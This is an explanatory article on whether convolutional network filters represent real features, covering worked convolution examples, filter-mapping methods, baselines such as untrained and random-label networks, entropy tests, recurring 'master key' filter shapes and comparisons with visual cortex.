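# Do the filters of a convolutional network represent real features? How to tell meaning from noise

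## Filters, feature maps and what a filter mapping claims

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that learns from example images to analyze new ones, usually by naming what they show. It slides small arrays of numbers, called filters, over the image, then slides more filters over the results, layer after layer. Convolutional networks date from the 1980s and became the standard tool of computer vision after 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet photo-labelling competition. AlexNet left the right label out of its five best guesses 16% of the time, compared with 26% for the next best entry. Transformers, a newer design, have since taken over part of computer vision work.

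Training sets the numbers in a convolutional network's filters, but it doesn't label what each filter does. A network with AlexNet's architecture has 1,376 filters in its five convolutional layers. To find out what they do, researchers map them to something they understand better, such as the word "lamp", or to the filters of a second network. A mapping can reflect something the network has learned, or it can be an accident of random numbers or of the search that produced it. A list of labelled filters looks much the same in either case, so judging a mapping takes some knowledge of how a filter works.

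### One response, computed by hand

Take a picture of 6 rows and 8 columns in which 1 stands for white and 0 for black. The outer two columns on each side are white and the middle four are black, so every row reads 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1. The picture comes from Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, which applies a filter of only two numbers to it. A 3×3 filter for vertical edges works the same way:

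```
1   0  -1
1   0  -1
1   0  -1
```

Laid over the top left corner of the picture, the filter covers this patch:

```
1   1   0
1   1   0
1   1   0
```

To get the filter's response at this position, we multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it and add up the nine products. Each row gives (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (−1 × 0) = 1, so the three rows give a response of 3.

On a plain white patch each row gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the response is 0. A horizontal edge also gives 0, because the left and right columns of the patch are identical. A vertical edge from black to white gives −3. The name "vertical-edge filter" is therefore fair, but looser than it seems. A diagonal edge, with rows 1 1 0, 1 0 0 and 0 0 0, gives 2, while a perfectly vertical edge between mid-grey (0.5) and black gives only 1.5. Anyone who had only these numbers would rank the diagonal edge above the faint vertical one. Even this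 nine-weight filter, which a person designed to detect vertical edges, mixes orientation with contrast in a single number.

### From responses to a feature map

The filter moves across the picture one pixel at a time, and the responses computed at each position form a new grid called the filter's feature map. Here the feature map has 4 rows and 6 columns, and every row is 3 3 0 0 −3 −3. The same nine weights apply at every position, so an edge produces the same response wherever it is in the picture.

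A unit, or channel, is a filter and its feature map treated as one detector. Usage in the literature is loose. For example, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) uses "filters", "channels", "neurons" and "units" interchangeably.

The size of the map follows from a formula that Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, derive. For an input i pixels wide, a filter k pixels wide, p zeros added at each side and a step of s pixels, the output width is

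o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With i = 8, k = 3, no added zeros and a step of 1, this gives 6. A border of zeros one pixel wide would keep the map at the full width of 8.

Strictly, the operation is a cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter in both directions before sliding it. As Dumoulin and Visin point out, the distinction doesn't matter when the weights are learned, since training with the other operation would produce the flipped filter.

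The layer then usually adds a constant, the bias, to every response and applies a nonlinear function. The most common one replaces negative numbers with zero. With a bias of zero, each row of the feature map becomes 3 3 0 0 0 0, and the black-to-white edge on the right disappears. The layer would need another filter, with the signs reversed, to detect that edge.

### Later layers and the 1×1 convolution

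The first layer reads the image itself, usually as three grids for red, green and blue. Each later layer reads the feature maps of the layer before. A filter in a later layer holds one small grid of weights for every incoming map, computes a response on each map separately, and adds these together. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* works through a case with two incoming maps and 2×2 grids. One map contributes 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37, the other contributes 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19, and the response is 56. In general, the response at row i and column j is

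y(i, j) = b + Σ_c Σ_u Σ_v w(c, u, v) · x(c, i + u, j + v),

where x holds the incoming values, w the weights and b the bias, c runs over the incoming maps, and u and v run over the rows and columns of the small grid.

Suppose one incoming map marks vertical edges and another marks horizontal ones. A filter with positive weights on both responds most strongly where the two meet, such as at the corner of a window frame. Stacking layers also widens the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect a single response. With 3×3 filters, the receptive field is 3×3 pixels after one layer and 5×5 after two.

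The number of weights in a filter grows quickly with the number of input maps. In the AlexNet-style networks that Li and colleagues trained, the fifth convolutional layer takes in 384 feature maps and puts out 256. A 3×3 filter on 384 maps has 3,456 weights, which is too many to interpret directly, so most work on deeper filters studies their responses instead. Some studies count each 3×3 grid of weights as a separate filter. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, counted over 1.4 billion this way from 647 trained networks.

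A 1×1 convolution is the smallest case. Its filter has one weight per incoming map, so it computes a weighted sum across the maps at each position and ignores neighbouring positions. It can combine filters that are not detectors into one that is. For example, suppose each of filter A's three rows is 0.6, 0.2, −0.4, and each of filter B's is −0.4, 0.2, 0.6. Both give 1.2 on plain white, so neither is a clean edge filter. A 1×1 convolution with weights 1 and −1 subtracts B's map from A's. The result is 0 on white and 2.4 − (−0.6) = 3 on the vertical edge from the example above, the same as for the filter designed by hand.

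Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) prove in *The Power of Linear Combinations* that a 1×1 convolution applied directly to the output of a larger convolution is equivalent to a single convolution whose filters are weighted sums of the original ones. The equivalence is only approximate, or fails, when a nonlinearity or a rescaling step comes between the two convolutions, as it often does in practice.

This is a problem for labeling filters one at a time. The network in the example detects vertical edges, but neither A nor B should be labeled a vertical-edge detector. Dive into Deep Learning similarly warns that training tunes a layer's channels jointly, so edge detection may correspond to a direction across many channels rather than to any single channel. A layer can also represent more features than it has units by using overlapping combinations of units, which is called superposition.

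### How training sets the weights

Before training, the weights are random. A common default is to draw each one independently from the range −a to a, where a = 1/√(c·k²), c is the number of incoming maps and k is the filter's width in pixels. For a 3×3 filter, a is 1/√27, or about 0.19, on a colour image and about 0.017 on 384 feature maps.

Training then repeats one cycle many times. The network processes a batch of images with known labels, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from those labels. The gradient of the loss gives the effect that a small change in each weight would have, and every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

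w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Dive into Deep Learning demonstrates the cycle on its two-number edge filter, whose correct weights are 1 and −1. The exercise starts from random weights, then compares the resulting feature map with the correct one and updates the weights, repeating this ten times. The squared error falls to 0.274 and the weights end at 1.04 and −0.93. The chapter repeats the exercise in three other software libraries, each with its own random start, and the weights end close to 1 and −1 each time.

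The exercise is easier in one respect than interpreting a real network, because it supplies the feature map that the filter should produce. An image classifier is trained on labels for whole images, and its loss depends only on the final output, so nothing in training requires any one filter to correspond to a property that people have a word for. The claim that some filters do is an empirical claim about the network and needs evidence.

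Training also doesn't determine which filter does what. Li and colleagues trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet from four random starts, and all four reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Shuffling the filters within any layer and rearranging the connections to match would leave a network's outputs unchanged. Filter 20 of one network therefore has no special relation to filter 20 of another, even when the two networks perform equally well.

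### Two kinds of filter mapping

A filter mapping assigns filters to something else, such as concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of unit 13 in a network trained to classify places, which detects table lamps. The method compares the region where a unit responds strongly with the regions that people have outlined and labelled in a large set of images, and gives the unit the label with the best overlap. Labelling the unit a table lamp detector means predicting that, in untested images, its feature map will be high where there is a table lamp and low where there is none.

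The other kind of filter mapping matches the filters of one network to those of another. For each filter in one network, Li and colleagues found the filter in the same layer of a second network whose responses correlated most strongly with its own over the ImageNet validation images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1. A typical claim based on such a mapping is that two matched filters, from networks with different random starts, detect the same thing. The claim doesn't involve a concept, and what both filters respond to may well have no name.

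The worst pairs in that layer had correlations of only about 0.3. They still appear in the mapping because a search for the best partner always returns one, just as a search for the best label always returns a label. The evidence for a mapping is therefore how well its pairs match relative to a baseline, not the fact that the search found pairs.

### Five ways to be misled

A mapping of either kind can look meaningful when it is not. There are five main ways for that to happen:

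- The weights may have stayed near their random start, and good accuracy does not rule this out: Gavrikov and Keuper froze all filters larger than 1×1 at their random values in several networks, trained the rest, and in four designs lost less than two percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.
- The structure in a filter may come from image statistics alone, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be alike, which holds for lamps and for everything else.
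- The match may be a product of chance, found by searching through many labels: Bau and colleagues try each unit against 1,197 concepts, which for a layer of 256 units makes 306,432 pairings.
- A different pattern may be doing the work, either a visible one that tends to accompany the named property or one that people cannot see at all.
- A map fitted between two networks may succeed by driving the second network into states that it never enters when it processes ordinary images.

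Gavrikov and Keuper compared 1.4 billion filters from networks trained for 11 kinds of task on 71 datasets, which ranged from natural scenes to medical scans and astronomy. Apart from a few outliers, the 3×3 patterns were fairly similar throughout. Gavrikov and Keuper treat random-looking weights as a sign of too little training, so an orderly-looking filter is good evidence that training took place. But because much the same filter turns up in networks trained on very different images, its orderly look is poor evidence about what it means.

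*Network Dissection* contains an example of the problem of accompanying patterns. Human annotators labelled one unit in the fourth layer of a place classifier "windows", while the automatic method labelled it "chequered". The windows of an office block form a chequered grid, so both labels fit many of the same pictures, and a high overlap score is not enough to choose between them. Testing the unit on pictures of chequered cloth, or of a single round window, might show which label is right.

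Invisible patterns are harder to detect, because looking at more pictures does not help. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes two early findings. A change to an image too slight for people to notice could alter a network's prediction at will, and images resembling white noise could be classified as particular objects with 99.99% confidence. These results show that patterns people cannot see can affect a network's predictions, but they concern the output of whole networks, so they do not show that any given filter depends on such patterns. Patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but can be destroyed by an imperceptible change are called non-robust features.

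The last item on the list arises mainly with stitching, in which a small trained layer joins the first part of one network to the last part of another. If the joined network classifies images well, that does not establish that the two networks represent images in similar ways, because the joining layer can evidently supply much of the agreement by itself. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that a joining layer trained for accuracy mostly produces internal states that a detector can tell apart from the second network's normal ones, often perfectly, while accuracy stays high. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched even clustered random noise into networks trained on ImageNet.

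### What a semantic mapping should satisfy

For a label such as "table lamp" to deserve belief, four conditions should hold.

The label should predict the unit's responses on images that weren't used to choose the label. The unit should respond to what the label describes and not to other things. A unit that responds to every lamp, but also to every other bright patch with a dark surround, is not a lamp detector.

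The score should also beat a baseline, which is the same measurement made where no meaning can be present, such as on an untrained network or with the labels shuffled. Without a baseline, a raw score is hard to interpret. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They looked for matching units in pairs of independently trained networks, then ran the identical procedure on untrained networks with three different random seeds. The untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with network size as it had in the trained ones. These networks were transformers, so the counts do not carry over to convolutional networks, but the same control can be used on them.

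The named property itself should also drive the response, not something that tends to appear with it. Table lamps often stand next to beds in dim rooms, so a unit labelled "table lamp" may be responding to the bed or the dim light. The label is well supported if the unit stops responding when someone edits the lamp out of the picture but leaves the bedroom intact, and responds again to a lamp on a beach.

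Finally, the network should use the unit. A feature map can respond reliably to lamps even if the layers above give it almost no weight. In that case, the label is correct but doesn't explain the network's behaviour. The usual test is ablation, switching the unit off and measuring what the network can no longer do.

A unit can meet any of these conditions and fail the others. Probably the most common problem is that a unit meets a condition only partly. A polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things, may pass a test for "lamp" on lamp pictures and still do something else most of the time. A failed test is also inconclusive because, as Bau and colleagues observe, a unit that matches an understandable concept will score badly if the labelled images don't include that concept.

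Much of this also applies to mappings between networks. A correlation between two filters should hold on new images and be stronger than the correlations found in untrained networks. Even then, the filters may detect different objects that often appear together. For example, a lamp filter in one network and a bed filter in another will tend to respond to the same photographs.

### Two senses of "genuine"

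A filter's feature can be real in two senses. It can mean something to people, and it can predict something in the data, such as the class of the image, whether or not anyone could describe it. Often both are true. For example, people know what a lamp is, and lamps help to tell a bedroom from a car park.

Bau and colleagues separated the two senses in an experiment. They took the 256 feature maps in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on images of places and applied a random rotation, which made each new map a weighted sum of all the old ones. This rotation is equivalent to a 1×1 convolution and loses no information. If f(x) stands for the original maps, g for the rest of the network and Q for the rotation, then undoing the rotation before the next layer gives g(QᵀQ f(x)) = g(f(x)), exactly the original output. The rotated layer therefore had the same predictive power, but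 the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one map fell by 80%.

The result supports the labels up to a point. The drop shows that this network's individual units match human concepts far more often than random mixtures of its feature maps do. If random mixtures had matched as many concepts, the labels would have mostly reflected a lenient scoring method. The result also shows that a layer can keep everything it needs for its task while most of its nameable units disappear.

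A unit without a name may therefore still carry real information, and it would be a mistake to call it noise. A unit can also have an obvious meaning but no predictive value on its own, for example if it responds cleanly to purple in a set of images where purple is equally common in every class. Someone explaining a network's decision to a patient or a judge needs features with names, but forecasting where the network will fail requires taking the unnamed ones into account too.

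## Checking the weights against random and untrained filters

Before running any images through a network, an investigator can compare its filters' weights with the random weights of an untrained network of the same design. If a trained layer's weights look no different from random ones, calling one of its filters an "edge detector" requires strong evidence from elsewhere. If they do look different, something shaped them, but not necessarily the labels on the training images.

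Judging single filters by eye is unreliable because nine weights can easily form a pattern by chance. A 3×3 grid looks like a crude edge detector if one outer column is entirely positive and the opposite one entirely negative, or if the same holds for the top and bottom rows. If each weight is independently positive or negative with equal probability, any given arrangement of these six signs has a probability of 1/64. Four arrangements qualify, so one random grid in 16 looks like an edge detector. An untrained layer with 64 incoming and 64 outgoing maps has 4,096 grids, so about 256 of them will look like edge detectors.

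### The entropy test

*CNN Filter DB* includes a test that avoids this problem by treating the layer as a whole. Gavrikov and Keuper compute it in four steps:

1. Write each 3×3 grid as a row of nine numbers, stack the n rows into a table, and subtract the average of each column.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition. This finds nine mutually perpendicular patterns, ordered so that the first accounts for as much of the variation among the filters as possible, the second for as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. Each pattern comes with a singular value, σ.
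3. Turn the singular values into shares of the variation, aᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ².
4. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log₁₀ aᵢ.

The entropy H is 0 if every filter in the layer is a scaled copy of one pattern, because that pattern has a share of 1. H reaches its maximum of log₁₀ 9, or about 0.954, if all nine patterns have equal shares. If one pattern accounts for 60% of the variation and the other eight for 5% each, H is 0.65.

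Independent random weights vary equally in all directions, so their entropy should be near the maximum. It falls a little short in a small layer, where the shares come out uneven by chance. To allow for this, Gavrikov and Keuper drew layers of different sizes from a normal distribution, recorded the lowest entropies, and fitted a curve to them:

T(n) = 1.26 / (1 + e^(−0.89 (log₂ n − 2.30))) − 0.31.

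They call a layer random if its H is greater than T(n), which is 0.905 for 64 grids and 0.950 for 4,096. Layers in their collection of 647 networks have an average H of 0.69, well below either threshold, and the average falls from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones.

Gavrikov and Keuper call random, sparse and low-diversity layers degenerate. In a sparse layer, many grids have all nine weights close to zero and produce almost empty feature maps. On average, 12% of a layer's grids are like this, but in about one layer in ten they make up more than half. In a low-diversity layer, the grids are near copies of each other and the entropy is close to 0. Sparsity and low diversity are both common in the deeper layers of large networks trained on easy tasks such as CIFAR-10. If fifty units in a low-diversity layer get the same label, they may be one pattern repeated fifty times.

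The entropy measures how varied a layer's filters are, so it cannot identify which ones are meaningful. For example, nine grids can be formed from the sequences (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) by using one sequence down the columns and one along the rows. These grids are mutually perpendicular, and one of them is the vertical-edge filter from the previous section. A layer that contained each grid equally often, at equal strength and with both signs, would have nine equal shares and an entropy of 0.954. The test would class this layer as random even though every filter in it is regular. Conversely, a layer made of scaled copies of a single random grid has an entropy of 0. A value between the extremes is still good evidence that training changed the layer.

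### Structure without meaningful labels

Filters shaped by training do not necessarily reflect the categories in the training labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, tested what happens without such categories by giving every training image a random label, so that a picture of a frog was as likely to be labelled "truck" as anything else. A large network can still memorise these labels, but the features that frogs or trucks have in common don't help it do so.

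Their analysis compares two covariance matrices. For the first, cut the training images into small patches and write each as a list of numbers, x. A 3×3 patch of a colour image gives 27 numbers. The covariance of the patches is

Σₓ = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ],

where E means the average over patches and μ is the average patch. Each entry records how strongly two of the 27 numbers vary together. The second matrix is the covariance of the weights, Σ_w = E[w wᵀ], where w is a first-layer filter written out in the same way and the average runs over filters and training runs. (The average filter is zero here, so there is no mean to subtract.)

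For example, suppose a patch has two neighbouring grey pixels, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9 because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The principal patterns, or eigenvectors, of its covariance matrix are the sum of the two pixels, (1, 1), with a variance of 1.9, and their difference, (1, −1), with a variance of 0.1. The difference is the two-number edge filter from Dive into Deep Learning.

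Maennel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training on random labels leaves Σ_w *aligned* with Σₓ, meaning that every eigenspace of Σₓ lies inside an eigenspace of Σ_w. When no two patterns have the same variance, the patches and the weights have the same principal patterns. The proof assumes that the patches follow a normal distribution centred on zero, that they are independent and don't overlap, and that the initial weights favour no direction. The result holds after any number of training steps, whatever the later layers look like.

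The proof relies on symmetry. The first layer uses patches and filters only through their dot products, which stay the same if we apply the same rotation or reflection to all the patches and all the initial first-layer filters. The loss and the updates to later layers therefore stay the same too, while the updates to the first-layer filters are transformed in the same way as the filters. If the rotation or reflection also leaves the distribution of patches unchanged, the transformed patches are as probable as the originals. So are the transformed initial filters, and because the labels are random, they are just as likely to go with the transformed patches. Every training run is therefore as probable as one whose final filters are transformed copies of its own, so the distribution of trained filters must share every symmetry of the distribution of patches.

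In the two-pixel case, swapping the pixels is such a symmetry, because it leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the difference. A run that ends with a filter made of p parts sum and q parts difference is therefore as likely as one that ends with p and −q. The products pq cancel in the average, so the two components are uncorrelated across filters, and the sum and the difference are also principal patterns of the weights.

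The proposition doesn't prove that training gives the weights structure. Untrained weights vary equally in every direction, so they are trivially aligned with any data. Structure appears only if training makes the weights vary more along some patterns than along others, and Maennel and colleagues rely on experiments to show that it does. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with 256 filters in its one convolutional layer, the spread of the weights along each pattern first increased with the spread of the patches along it and then decreased. The curve had a similar shape with real and random labels. Maennel and colleagues suggest that the network learns patterns with more variance faster, but that training holds back those with the most variance because they would drown out the rest.

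The same network also showed the alignment itself, even though real patches overlap and don't follow a normal distribution. For each principal pattern v of the patches, the measure of misalignment adds up

√((vᵀ Σ_w v)(vᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ v)) − 1,

which is zero when v is also a principal pattern of the weights. The total stayed very small throughout training compared with the total for a randomly chosen set of perpendicular patterns. This was again true for both kinds of labels, which Maennel and colleagues explain by noting that a 3×3 patch contains almost no information about what the whole picture shows.

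To make the effect visible, they trained 70 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, using 5×5 filters in the first layer. The principal patterns of the 4,480 resulting filters looked like those of the image patches, or like mixtures of two of them. The alignment was not obvious by eye in individual filters. Seeing it required averaging over many filters, and even then only the leading patterns were stable. Between two separate groups of 30 networks, the first pattern had a similarity of 0.974, where 1 is identical, but the eleventh had only 0.598.

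The structure also helped with later training. Networks that had first trained on random labels usually learned new images faster than networks starting from scratch. In a small network with one convolutional layer, Maennel and colleagues replaced the filters with new random ones that had the same covariance. The new filters sped up training by the same amount, within measurement error. So in that network, almost all of the filters' benefit came from their covariance, which depends on the statistics of image patches and contains no information about categories.

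A filter mapping can therefore be compared with a network of the same design trained on shuffled labels, as well as with an untrained network. Training on shuffled labels can produce first-layer filters that differ from random weights, resemble image patterns and speed up later learning. The uneven variances also lower the entropy, so a layer can pass the entropy test without having learned anything about what the images show. The result is strongest for the first layer. In later layers of networks trained on random labels, many units specialised in the memorised images and responded to few others, which sometimes slowed later learning.

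### Accurate networks with frozen random filters

Random-label training shows that filters can have structure without semantic content. Networks can also be accurate when their filters have no learned structure. Gavrikov and Keuper froze the 3×3 filters of several designs at random values, and four of the designs stayed accurate on CIFAR-10. The others did much worse, and the difference depends on whether a 1×1 convolution follows the frozen filters.

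A 1×1 convolution can build new filters because filters add like vectors. A 3×3 grid is a list of nine numbers, so any nine grids that are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) can produce every possible grid as a weighted sum. Nine grids of continuous random numbers are independent with probability 1. The calculation is short enough to do by hand for filters of two weights, where two filters suffice. Let the random filters be A = (0.3, 0.1) and B = (0.1, 0.2), and let the target be the edge filter (1, −1). The weights a and b must satisfy

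0.3a + 0.1b = 1
0.1a + 0.2b = −1,

which gives a = 6 and b = −8. As a check, 6 × 0.3 − 8 × 0.1 = 1 and 6 × 0.1 − 8 × 0.2 = −1. For a 3×3 target there are nine equations with nine unknowns.

A solution can exist and still be hard to learn. If B were (0.3, 0.11), almost parallel to A, the solution would be about 137 and −133, and training would have to find two large numbers that nearly cancel. Having more random filters makes such combinations unnecessary. Filters on several incoming maps also require more random filters. With c incoming maps, a full filter has 9c weights, and the 1×1 convolution multiplies all the weights of a random filter by the same number, so producing every possible filter takes 9c linearly independent random ones.

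The accuracy lost by freezing the filters follows this logic:

| | 1×1 convolution after the 3×3 filters | No such convolution |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.6 to 1.9 points | at least 16 points |
| ImageNet | 3.21 to 8.19 points | 35.34 points |

For CIFAR-10, the left column contains ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a wide ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2, and the right column contains smaller ResNets. The ImageNet figure in the right column comes from ResNet-18 alone, and Gavrikov and Keuper trained each ImageNet network only once.

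These designs differ in size and in other ways, so Gavrikov and Keuper also ran a cleaner comparison. In a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, they replaced each 3×3 layer with a larger 3×3 layer and a 1×1 convolution that reduced the maps to their original number. Each pair is equivalent to a single ordinary 3×3 layer because there is nothing nonlinear between the two. They then increased the number of random filters in steps. With 8 times the usual number, the frozen networks overtook networks of the same modified design with learned filters. With 128 times the usual number, they reached 91.89% accuracy, compared with 91.60% for the original network with learned filters. The standard errors or spreads quoted for these two figures are 0.10 and 0.23 over four runs, so it is safer to treat the result as a tie. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the figures were 61.31% and 60.84%.

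A layer with random weights isn't necessarily useless. In the frozen networks, the learning took place in the 1×1 weights, which combine the random 3×3 filters. Gavrikov and Keuper applied their entropy test to the combined filters and found that, in the first layer, these were close to random when there were few filters to combine. As the number grew, the entropy of the combined filters fell to slightly below that of the original network. Someone who examined only the 3×3 weights would have found noise, even though the combined filters had as much structure as ordinary learned ones.

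The remedy is to multiply the two layers together before looking at the weights. If a nonlinearity or rescaling step between them prevents this, the investigator has to study how the pair responds to images instead.

### The same shapes in many networks

Depthwise-separable networks apply each spatial filter to only one incoming map, then combine the results with a 1×1 convolution. For 96 incoming and 96 outgoing maps and 7×7 filters, a depthwise-separable layer needs 13,920 weights, while a standard layer needs 451,584. Its spatial filters are also easier to inspect, because each is a single grid instead of a stack of dozens or hundreds.

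These grids are strikingly repetitive. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, sorted millions of trained depthwise filters by shape and found a few clusters that recur in all layers. Most resemble Gaussian functions or functions derived from them. A Gaussian filter is a smooth bump that blurs a map. Subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one gives a filter for spots, and the derivative of a Gaussian, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a filter for edges. The clusters included over 90% of the filters in ConvNeXt and over 95% in ConvNeXt V2, two families of modern networks.

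In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues proposed that depthwise filters tend towards a general set of shapes regardless of dataset, task or architecture. To test this, they split ImageNet into man-made and natural objects and trained a small ConvNeXt on the man-made half. They moved its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest on the natural half. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that had learned its own filters. Shuffling the transferred filters across layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%, and repeating the filters of the first three layers throughout the network gave 86.9% again.

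This is strong evidence against the common assumption that the spatial filters in deep layers are specialised for particular objects. It is weaker evidence that the filters' specific shapes matter, because the 1×1 convolutions could adapt to whatever filters they were given. MobileNet v2, also a depthwise-separable network, lost less than two points on CIFAR-10 with random filters. Training a third network around frozen random filters on the same half of ImageNet would show how much of the 86.9% is due to the shapes.

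In a later experiment, described in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) replaced the filters of trained networks and measured accuracy without retraining, so the networks could not adapt to the new filters. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to describe each 7×7 filter by a single number between 0 and 1. They then decoded fifty evenly spaced values of that number into fifty candidate filters. For each original filter y, they found the candidate x and the numbers a and b that brought ax + b closest to y, and replaced y with ax + b. If x has an average of zero and a length of 1, the best a is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in x and y, and the best b is the average of y.

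The team then removed candidates one at a time, always the one whose loss did the least damage, and refined the survivors. Accuracy held up until about eight shapes remained. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for three of the networks:

| | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 Huge | HorNet Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of original filters | 6,624 | 49,632 | 17,232 |
| Original accuracy | 83.0% | 86.3% | 83.5% |
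| Eight selected shapes | 76.7% | 82.8% | 78.1% |
| Ten evenly spaced shapes | 1.0% | 2.0% | 70.5% |
| Eight random shapes | 0.10% | 0.09% | 1.0% |

Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy. The search used the Tiny network, so the other two networks are a fairer test, and their results are at least as good as Tiny's.

The random baseline shows that the fit was not so flexible that any eight shapes would have worked. It is an easy baseline to beat, because a random 7×7 pattern has 49 unrelated numbers and rarely resembles a smooth filter. The ten evenly spaced shapes are a more informative test because they came from the same autoencoder as the selected eight. They failed almost completely in the ConvNeXt networks, so the choice of shapes mattered a great deal there. In HorNet they kept most of the accuracy, so the case for these particular eight is weaker in that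 design.

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*, found simple formulas for all eight filters. One is a Gaussian blur, and another sharpens the map by subtracting a smoothed second derivative from it. The other six are first derivatives, which respond to edges. Two of these are centred, and four are finer and sit about half a grid step off centre. Lindeberg and colleagues built each idealised filter by smoothing with a discrete version of the Gaussian and then taking differences between neighbouring values. They tried several ways of choosing the amount of smoothing, and matching the spatial spread of each learned filter worked better than minimising the difference between the weights directly. A ConvNeXt V2 Tiny network using only the eight idealised filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that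 had learned its filters from scratch.

The formulas come from scale-space theory, which predates these networks by decades. The theory requires, for example, that all positions and directions be treated alike and that blurring an image never create new detail. From such requirements, and without using object categories, it derives Gaussians and their derivatives as the natural first filters for any visual system. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) describes a related construction for 3×3 filters. Each layer applies ten frozen filters (five recurring principal patterns and their negatives), and training sets only the 1×1 convolutions.

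The same few shapes recur across thousands of filters in separately trained networks, which would not happen by chance, so they are not accidents of one random start. But a widely shared shape is poor evidence of what a particular filter means, as with the 3×3 filters that Gavrikov and Keuper compared across datasets. A Gaussian blur smooths a map that marks lamps in the same way as it smooths a map that marks fur. The 1×1 weights that produced the map determine which of these it marks.

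It is also unclear why the shapes recur. They may recur because they are the best tools for recognising objects, or because they follow from the statistics of images, as the alignment in Maennel and colleagues' networks did. Training a depthwise network on random labels and sorting its filters in the same way would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

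Comparisons with the brain offer a different kind of evidence. If a network's units respond to images much as human visual cortex does, its filters may have picked up something real about vision. As with concept labels, the obvious baseline is an untrained network, and several researchers have reported that it does surprisingly well. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, reported that an untrained network matched the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, better than a trained one did.

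Leutenegger used brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 pictures of objects from the THINGS collection. The networks had three convolutional layers, and the trained version classified 75% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for the untrained one. The networks were compared with the brain using representational similarity analysis. For every pair of pictures, this method computes how different the two response patterns are in the network and in V1, then correlates the two lists of differences by rank. It never matches single units to single points in the brain. The untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022. Both scores are low, but the gap was larger than the uncertainty from the choice of pictures.

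Later the same year Leutenegger traced the gap to how he had prepared the brain data. He had measured the difference between two patterns as 1 − r, where r is their correlation across voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every picture, and this shared profile can hide differences in how they respond to different pictures.

Suppose three voxels have average responses of 10, 20 and 30. One picture changes them by 1, −2 and 1, and another has exactly the opposite effect, changing them by −1, 2 and −1. The raw patterns are (11, 18, 31) and (9, 22, 29). Their correlation is 0.94, so their difference, defined as one minus the correlation, is only 0.06. After subtracting each voxel's average, the correlation is −1 and the difference is 2, the largest possible.

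Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, repeated the analysis with three ways of preparing the data. He also added a second collection, the Natural Scenes Dataset, with eight people. The table gives the untrained network's score minus the trained network's:

| Preparation of the brain data | THINGS | Natural Scenes Dataset |
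|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Normalised over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Normalised within each scanning session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The middle row explains the original result. All 720 THINGS pictures came from one session, so normalising over the entire experiment left that session's average profile in the data. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the pictures were spread over 30 sessions, and the same step removed the profile. Before loading the raw Natural Scenes data, Leutenegger predicted that the untrained network would do better on them, and it did for all eight people.

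With the shared profile left in, the differences between patterns mostly reflect how strongly each picture drives the response overall. This is more true of the untrained network than the trained one, so the untrained network's differences match better. The two networks predicted the strength of the response to each picture about equally well, so accuracy at that doesn't explain the better match. When Leutenegger removed the effect of overall strength from both sides of the comparison, the untrained network's advantage in the Natural Scenes Dataset went from 0.116 to −0.009.

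He also used ridge regression, which the shared profile cannot affect. It predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of network features, with a penalty on large weights, and a constant term for each voxel accounts for its average response. The trained network did better in both collections, and for all eight people in the second. In THINGS, however, the untrained network remained ahead by 0.023 when Leutenegger measured differences as straight-line distances, which don't depend on a shared profile either, and he found no explanation. The untrained network had no such advantage in the second collection.

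Comparing two networks has the same pitfall, because units also differ in their average response. Anyone who compares networks by correlating their response patterns should subtract each unit's average first, or at least report the result with and without this step.

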